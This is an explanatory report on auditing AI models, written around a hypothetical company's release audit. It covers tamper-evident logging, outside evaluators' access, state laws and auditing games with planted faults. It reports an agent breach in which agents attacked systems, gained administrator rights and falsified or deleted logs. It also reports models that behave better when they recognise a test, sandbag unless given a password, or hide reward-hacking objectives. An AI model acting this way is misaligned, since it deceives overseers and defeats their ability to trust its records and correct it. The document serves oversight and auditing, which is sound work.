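An analyst at Marram can read an explanation correctly and still have no effect on the release, because the finding has to pass through several other people first. Suppose the analyst audits 40 conversations. In 14 of them the NLA describes the assistant as suspecting a test, and the assistant's safety warnings are fuller in those 14 than in the other 26. The analyst rewords the 14 prompts to look like ordinary requests, and the warnings get shorter. Real customers may therefore be getting the short ones. The finding then travels like this:

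1. The analyst saves the case in a shared folder, where an engineer could change "14" to "4".
2. The head of the team condenses a dozen cases into one page. This one becomes "some signs of test recognition", with no mention of the warnings.
3. The managers, busy with the launch, read the page four days after the release.
4. Marram's report to the regulator states that testers saw no harmful answers, which is true, and leaves the finding out.

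Only the engineer would have falsified anything. The vague summary, the late reading and the omission could all come from honest people in a hurry. Delay can matter even when detection is quick. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to a case in which OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the run until 2.5 hours after that.

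### Protecting the record

Nobody can quietly rewrite an append-only log, the kind that Sigstore keeps, because each entry gets a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

cₙ = H(entryₙ, cₙ₋₁)

H is the function that computes the hash. If someone changes entry 50, c₅₀ changes and so does every later value. A person who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so Marram should send the latest value to an outsider every evening. If an engineer then rewrites Tuesday's entry on Friday, the result won't match the value the outsider received on Tuesday. Entries written since the last value was sent can still be changed without detection. People can also fail to make an entry, but if Marram numbers its audit cases in advance, a missing case 31 will be easy to notice.

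Marram can sign findings as well as model files. If the analyst signs an entry, nobody else can write in the analyst's name, and the analyst can't plausibly deny the entry later. The managers should also sign a timestamped receipt for each finding, so that Marram can prove whether they had it before the launch.

A chain of hashes reveals that an entry was deleted but can't restore it. To recover the entry, Marram needs a copy on a separate system that neither the assistant nor the engineers who trained it can write to.

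Of these measures, only reproducible runs test the finding itself. Another person can repeat the inspection and check whether the result is the same, which exposes both invented numbers and honest mistakes. This requires the weights, the exact tokens, the layer, the tool versions and any random settings that the NLA used. It doesn't require storing every activation, since Marram can recompute them. In a model with 40 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, at two bytes each, the activations for a 10,000-token conversation take up about 3.3 gigabytes, while the tokens take up about 40 kilobytes.

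Logs, signatures and backups preserve an entry as it was first recorded, even if it was false.

### Evidence from the Hugging Face breach

This happened in the July breach of Hugging Face. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's investigation found that the main attack began on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and 13. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

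Agents had falsified the record of their actions in roughly 7% of transcripts, or at least 96. METR expects the true number to be somewhat higher because its automated search missed some cases. The falsifications it found were obvious to a reader, and the agents' stated aim in these cases was to fool an automated scorer, not human investigators. But an append-only log would have stored the false results just as it would real ones. To catch false results, a company needs a second record of the same events from a system the agents can't reach.

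Separate storage seems to have worked better. Some agents edited or deleted log files inside their own sandboxes, but copies existed elsewhere. The investigators found no case up to July 13 in which an agent had changed the official transcripts after the fact. They couldn't say the same for later dates, because agents broke into more of OpenAI's systems over the following days and those events were outside the agreed scope.

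The investigators also lacked several kinds of evidence:

- **The main model.** Because it was no longer available, they couldn't rerun any episode or examine its activations. OpenAI stated that it had deactivated and encrypted the model.
- **Direct access to OpenAI's systems.** They could ask for data, and OpenAI provided more on several occasions. The first set, about 285 transcripts, came from OpenAI's own search for signs of intrusion. A broader search later produced 1,196, with some overlap.
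- **The times of individual actions.** The transcripts had only approximate start and end times. The investigators reconstructed the rest and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.
- **Some of the activity.** Most transcripts had small gaps, partly because resets of the agents' environments had erased recent entries.
- **A message board copied in time.** OpenAI copied it on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator rights on the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered it much, but couldn't rule this out.

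The investigators measured the gaps in their transcripts in a way that Marram could copy. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The check worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events.

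Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. These AI analysts made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One summary didn't make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. METR didn't catch its AI analysts lying, but isn't confident it would have noticed if they had.

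METR published all of these limits, which makes its report more credible. Rein, who works there, concludes more generally that companies should treat transcripts as untrusted input and the systems that record them as critical to security. METR has also proposed that companies systematically log such incidents and investigate the most serious in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. For interpretability, the most important addition would be a way for investigators to run a quarantined model under security controls.

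### What outside evaluators may see and publish

An evaluator that needs a company's permission to return isn't fully independent, even if it takes no fee. OpenAI used its redaction rights over METR's report to limit direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, though the private version had more than 100. METR also acknowledged that its concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its judgment calls on drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

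*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the August report and was agreed under older terms. It discloses that Anthropic could veto its publication and redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) then announced employee-like access for a METR team. The team has six members, with company equipment and internal tools, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes but can require redactions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

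In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it was unable to discuss. A much shallower review, based on one document, was published in full. Deeper access turns up more that a company wants to keep secret, so the public has to trust METR's judgment about evidence it might have hoped to check.

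METR used its freedom to disagree in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named four assessors, whose terms were narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes terms for all four.

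| Evaluator | Access | Right to publish | Redaction | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six staff | Yes, with no veto | Non-public information; METR can disclose whether it mattered | None among the rights METR lists |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, with limits on what employees say | Confidential information, but not findings just for being unfavourable | OpenAI can request one |
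| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Yes | Confidential information | OpenAI can request one |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models with their raw reasoning, and selected internal tests | Yes, except results on internal-only models | Non-public information; Transluce can disclose whether it mattered | OpenAI can request one |
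| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Findings as the work progresses | Confidential information | OpenAI can request one |

Apollo Research's reports have a serious limit, because it can't publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, but an employee's warning could still reach Apollo without reaching the public. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships.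 Transluce itself says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix the problems assessors find before publication. Delay is reasonable for a security hole that outsiders could exploit, but customers have a stronger claim to be told, before they use a model, that it behaves differently when it detects signs of a test.

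Goodfire is the only one of the four whose stated job is to study model internals, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it gives the public little independent evidence about what is inside them.

### The argument over white-box access

Casper and colleagues argue for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). An auditor who can only send queries may find a fault, but learns little from failing to find one. With access to the weights and activations, the auditor can search for failures more efficiently, interpret the model's computation, and fine-tune the model to see what it can do. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documentation, training data and the developer's own test results, since these can reveal problems that the finished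 model doesn't.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing only the final version comes too late. Some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that drove the July breach was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a pre-release audit would not have covered it.

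Developers have real reasons to be cautious about sharing information. Anthropic says that some details could help malicious actors and that others, such as how much computing power it uses, are commercially sensitive. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because of concerns about trade secrets. These are mostly reasons to keep information from leaving the company, and much weaker reasons to keep auditors from seeing it. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run white-box tools on the developer's own secure machines without being able to copy the weights, under contracts that penalise leaks.

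Marram is too small to expect METR to send a team to work inside the company, but it has cheaper options. It could appoint an internal auditor who had no part in building the assistant and who reports to the board instead of the managers. It could pay an outside specialist to rerun a sample of its cases. Or it could ask an outsider to review its written report, as METR (2026) did for Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw the unredacted version and also judged the redactions, which helps readers who can't see what is missing. But the quality of such a review depends on the evidence the company has gathered.

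An internal auditor would fail one of Anthropic's criteria for evaluators, that they not depend financially on the company. Marram could reduce the problem by letting its auditor send findings straight to the board, so that a vague summary or a slow manager would do less damage. Transluce's agreement has a similar arrangement, under which a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete, unredacted findings.

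### What state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers may redact trade secrets from these documents, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

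The law also bars developers from punishing employees responsible for safety who report a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It doesn't require an outside audit.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Unlike California's law, it has no whistleblower section. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

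Neither California nor New York requires anyone to inspect a model's internals. The Illinois audits come closest, but an auditor can check much of a company's paperwork without examining the model's activations. A large developer could still bind itself by promising white-box tests before each release in its published framework, since skipping them could then bring a penalty of up to $1 million under California's law. Marram's revenue is far below New York's threshold, so its own regulator would have to ask for such tests directly.

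### The least a report should state

An outsider can't repeat most inspections and has to judge them from the report. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. For an inspection of a model's internals, a report should state at least the following:

1. **The model.** The hash of the weights that the inspectors examined, and whether customers are using the same ones.
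2. **The inspectors.** Who they were, who chose and paid them, and what else they stood to gain or lose.
3. **The access.** What they could see, what they asked for, and what the company refused.
4. **The inputs.** Who selected the conversations or transcripts, by what rule, and roughly how much relevant activity is missing.
5. **The tools.** Which layers they read, with which probes or explainers, and how often those tools are wrong on this model.
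6. **The findings.** Every finding that the inspectors confirmed, with the counts, and any they disagreed about. Marram's report would have to include the 14 conversations and the shorter warnings.
7. **The dates.** When the inspectors reached each finding, when the decision-makers received it, when they decided, and whether anyone delayed publication.
8. **The changes.** Who could edit or redact the report, whether they did, whether the conclusions depend on what they removed, and who has read the full version.
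9. **The records.** Where the logs, tokens and weights are, how long the company will keep them, and who may use them to run the inspection again.

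## Running an audit and testing whether it finds planted faults

Even if Marram's report contains all of this and lists no faults, the managers and the regulator still need to know whether the audit would have found a fault if there had been one. That depends partly on the inputs, whose effect Marram can estimate with a formula. To test the rest of the procedure, Marram has to plant faults and see whether its own auditors find them.

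### How many inputs are enough

If a fault shows on a share p of inputs, and Marram runs n inputs chosen at random, the chance that the fault shows at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault shows on one input in 1,000, testing 3,000 random inputs gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A fault that shows on one input in 10,000 would take about 30,000 inputs for the same chance.

The formula assumes that somebody notices the fault whenever it appears. If the analysts and their tools recognise it only half the time, the chance of finding it with 3,000 inputs falls from 95% to 78%.

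Random inputs are also inefficient for finding faults confined to one topic. Suppose the assistant gives bad advice on half of all questions about a certain reagent, and 0.01% of customers' requests mention it. A random sample of 3,000 requests has only a 14% chance of revealing the fault, while ten questions about the reagent have a 99.9% chance. Marram should therefore add a few questions about every hazardous substance to its random sample.

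Neither approach works against a supplier who chose a rare trigger, such as one particular ten-digit order number. Adding more inputs won't fix this, so Marram needs a backdoor scanner as well.

### Whether the model recognises the test

The calculation also fails if the model behaves well because it has recognised a test. Recognition is unlikely to be random, because the inputs most likely to reveal a dangerous fault are often the ones that look most like a safety test. If the model recognises every input that would reveal the fault and hides the fault on those, the chance of seeing it is zero. Random recognition may matter much less. If the model hid its fault on a random 26% of the 3,000 inputs, the chance of seeing it would fall only from 95% to 89%.

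Evaluation awareness is a model's internal representation that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for it in Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 of Anthropic's evaluations. They used an NLA to generate explanations for 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, and counted the model as aware if any explanation described a test. On ten of the evaluations, the model counted as aware in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten it never wrote that it might be in a test. Anthropic gives the figures for two of them, 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems. In real conversations on claude.ai, the figure was below 1%.

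A grader that read 50 explanations per transcript and wrongly flagged one explanation in 200 would mark 22% of transcripts as aware. The low figure for real conversations shows that such errors were rare there. They might still be more common on programming problems, where an NLA's explanation could mention a benchmark simply because the text resembles one.

Nobody can observe directly what a model represents about its situation, so the researchers had no right answers to check against. Instead, they made three comparisons in which evaluation awareness ought to rise or fall:

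1. They compared tests with real use, as above.
2. They took the difference in activations between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched prompt that didn't. Adding this difference to the model's activations raised the NLA's measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
3. They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. The measure was the same or lower on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

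The second comparison shows that the NLA responds when somebody adds a representation of being tested, but not that every reading without that intervention is correct. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the measure moves in the right direction, so a reading of 20% does not mean that the model took 20% of the transcripts for tests. Marram could use an NLA to find out which of two prompts looks more like a test to the model, but not to certify that the model hasn't recognised a prompt as a test.

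One of the rewritten prompts would suit Marram well. The original was a multiple-choice question about an unknown compound. In the rewrite, a user who has just made a compound in the lab gives the same measurements and asks which of four isomers it is. Marram can write each of its tests in both styles and compare the answers, as its analyst did with the 14 suspicious conversations. If the safety warnings are shorter in the realistic version, the original test overstated how careful the assistant is. Matching answers would be reassuring, though the model may have identified both versions as tests.

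### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a fault in a model and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. The game tests the inputs, tools and readers together.

In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran a game with a model trained to exploit errors in its reward model, the software that scores answers during training. The model first learned from documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and conceal why. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams investigating the model discovered its hidden objective. The available tools included sparse autoencoders, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that success in earlier work on this task depended crucially on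 access to the training data.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that took on the same challenge with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. The agent could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the planted documents, but failed with one trained on other text. The successful autoencoder may therefore have worked mostly as a complicated way of searching the training data, which would be of little use to an auditor who doesn't have that data.

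Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an NLA could help an auditor find a planted fault without searching the training data. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 various combinations of tools and asked it to find the root cause of odd behaviour in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained on planted documents. The NLA started as a copy of that model but was not itself trained on the documents. Without access to the training data, agents with the NLA succeeded in 12–15% of runs, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it and found NLA explanations that linked the chocolate to known reward-model biases.

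This is progress on a hard task, but at least 85% of the runs still failed. If each run had an independent 12% chance of success, 18 runs would give a 90% chance of at least one success. But the runs share an agent and an NLA, so they will tend to fail together, and somebody would have to pick out the correct report from many wrong ones. NLAs also didn't help the agents find significantly more of the individual habits. Agents that could search all of the training data mostly searched the later stages, so they did worse than agents that could search only the early data, which contained the planted documents.

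The UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game went worse for the auditors. A red team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms. A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models. They could read transcripts, change prompts and use probes, and they had one weaker model they knew was harmless.

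They classified one of the five correctly. They suspected all three harmless models, and the only model they judged fit for use was one of the sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, when guessing would have got two or three. AISI counts ten detection methods in the study, but the researchers tried some of them only after the game, when they knew the answers.

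| Method uses | Methods | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | Reading transcripts; prompting for better performance; having the model write the user's messages | Unreliable, with many false alarms |
| Internals | Deception probes; after the game, sandbagging probes, sparse autoencoders and adding noise to the weights | Deception probes pointed to one sandbagger but also reacted to harmless habits; the others gave mixed results |
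| Further training | One correct answer from the same test; correct answers from other tests; training the model not to refuse | The first restored both sandbaggers' performance, the second only one's, the third neither's |

The deception probes were arguably the best method in the first phase. They gave one sandbagger high scores across many tasks, but the team didn't trust the scores enough to act on them. A probe is little use in an audit unless someone has already established what a high score means. Training on one correct answer worked better, but it also improved some harmless models by ten percentage points or more. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* therefore recommends that developers use this training to remove possible sandbagging, even when they can't tell whether there was any. The game had one blue team and few models, so we can't infer a general success rate from it.

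Auditors do better when a model makes no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of Anthropic's release audit that relied on the models' output. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each of five models, and a researcher had two hours to judge them. He correctly identified the three saboteurs and the two harmless models. The agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the saboteurs.

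The agent had flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but left them out of its overall summaries. A few such transcripts barely change an average. If five of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for concerning behaviour and the rest score 2, the average is 2.02. The researcher succeeded by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself, and Marram's analysts should do the same with the output of any automated tool.

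### Whether planted faults are too easy to find

All these games used faults that researchers had planted, usually by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that this can make the auditor's job unrealistically easy. They compared models' activations on the first five tokens of ordinary web pages before and after fine-tuning. An AI agent given the results identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat with the models. Ordinary chat training left little or no such trace, so a tool that does well on planted faults may be detecting narrow training instead of anything wrong with the model.

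Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace, but later work suggests that this remedy isn't dependable. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues planted three harmless habits in small models, such as mentioning submarines whenever the military came up. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each habit appeared about equally often. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing in unrelated text made the habit harder to find in two, easier in two and about the same in four. Building the habit into the model's original training, which is more realistic, often made it harder to find. Oracles also identified the habit less often in models that had learned it from another model's answers (16% of cases, compared with 41%).

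Sheshadri and colleagues found similar differences in larger models using AuditBench, a benchmark of models with 14 different hidden behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter on the same benchmark. Averaged over all the tools, an AI investigator succeeded in 51% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest. In the hardest group, the investigator did worse with nine of the twelve added tools than with chat alone. Tools can distract an investigator, and even relevant evidence may not lead it to the right idea. For example, a sparse autoencoder pointed to programming-contest formats in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles.

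Planting a fault can also make it harder to find. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace show that some training methods damage a model so badly that it can no longer hold a normal conversation. They examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models with the logit lens, which reads off the words an activation points towards. The lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). A tool may therefore fail a test because the test model was damaged, although a correlation across 19 models doesn't prove that the damage caused the difference.

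Planted faults are a fair test of whether an audit can find a malicious supplier's backdoor, which is itself a planted fault, provided that Marram includes the hard kinds. They are less informative about accidental faults. NLAs helped Anthropic trace Claude's unexpected Russian replies to faulty training data, but that is one case, and Karvonen and colleagues consider it unclear whether success in auditing games carries over to natural faults. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* adds that deliberately trained sandbaggers may be harder to catch than accidental ones because they don't need to reason about when to underperform.

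### Combining checks

Since every method in these games missed something, Marram will want several. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same fault only 1% of the time. If eight of those ten percentage points have a shared cause, the two checks together miss about 8%. In general, if each check misses a share m and the shared cause accounts for s of it, both miss

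s + (m − s)² / (1 − s)

With m = 10% and s = 8%, this comes to 8.04%. A third check with the same weakness would barely change the figure, but one that missed 30% of faults for unrelated reasons would reduce it to about 2.4%. Marram should therefore prefer a mediocre check that misses faults for different reasons to another good one with the same weakness.

The likeliest shared causes are these:

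- **One explainer.** Both analysts may be reading the same NLA.
- **One training set.** A probe and a text classifier fitted on the same labelled examples will tend to miss whatever the examples left out.
- **One supplier.** Marram's original model and its NLA came from the same site.
- **One set of inputs.** In AuditBench, the sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle each used 50 generic prompts. None of the white-box tools helped with models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, perhaps because the prompts never raised the subject. Having the models write users' messages exposed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the easier versions.
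- **One AI judge.** If the same model grades the results of every check, its mistakes affect them all.

Adding checks produces more false alarms, so a flag from any one check should trigger an investigation, and only a confirmed finding should stop the release.

### An audit plan for Marram

Marram can run its release audit and an auditing game at the same time:

1. **Set the terms.** The managers and analysts write down which faults they are looking for, what they hope to claim and what results would justify it.
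2. **Plant the faults.** A contractor makes 20 copies of the assistant. Ten get a fault, such as wrong advice about one reagent, and ten get a harmless habit. The contractor uses several training methods, makes the faults appear about equally often, and checks that every copy can still hold a normal conversation.
3. **Hide the real model.** The contractor gives the copies and the release candidate random names, so that the analysts examine all 21 with equal care. They may not compare the models with one another, because in an ordinary audit they would have only one.
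4. **Choose the inputs.** Each model gets 3,000 random customer requests, plus targeted questions in both a test-like and a realistic style.
5. **Inspect separately.** One analyst uses the NLA and the other uses an explainer from a different supplier. Each reads the highest-scoring transcripts and records a verdict before they talk.
6. **Confirm.** The analysts follow up each flag with a causal test or a change to the prompt.
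7. **Reveal and count.** The contractor identifies the models. If each analyst missed three of the ten faults, unrelated mistakes would lead them to miss about one in common. Missing the same three would suggest a shared cause.

A test with ten planted faults can expose a poor procedure but is too small to show that a procedure is excellent. If the analysts find all ten, their true success rate on such faults could be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. If they correctly find no fault in all ten harmless copies, their false positive rate could be as high as 26%, at the same confidence level.

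| Result | What Marram may claim |
|---|---|
| No fault in 3,000 random requests | A fault showing on at least 0.1% of such requests would probably have appeared, unless the model recognised the test or the analysts overlooked it |
| Same behaviour on test-like and realistic prompts | No sign that the model behaves better when a prompt looks like a test |
| All ten planted faults found, no harmless copy flagged | The procedure usually finds faults of these kinds, planted in these ways |
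| Six of ten found | The same for the kinds it found reliably, with the missed kinds listed and no claim about them |
| Several harmless copies flagged | A flag is a reason to investigate, not evidence of a fault |
| Nothing found in the release candidate | No fault found, stated alongside the game's results |
| A confirmed fault in the release candidate | That the fault exists; Marram should delay the release |

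None of these results would let Marram claim that the assistant has no backdoor. On that question, Marram has to report the scanner's result and the checks on its suppliers separately.

The analysts can't play the same game twice, so Marram will need new faults for its next audit. AI investigators can repeat an old game without remembering it, so they are useful for comparing tools between audits. Marram should also keep the ten faulty copies away from the servers that answer customers, and check the released file's hash to make sure none has gone out by mistake.
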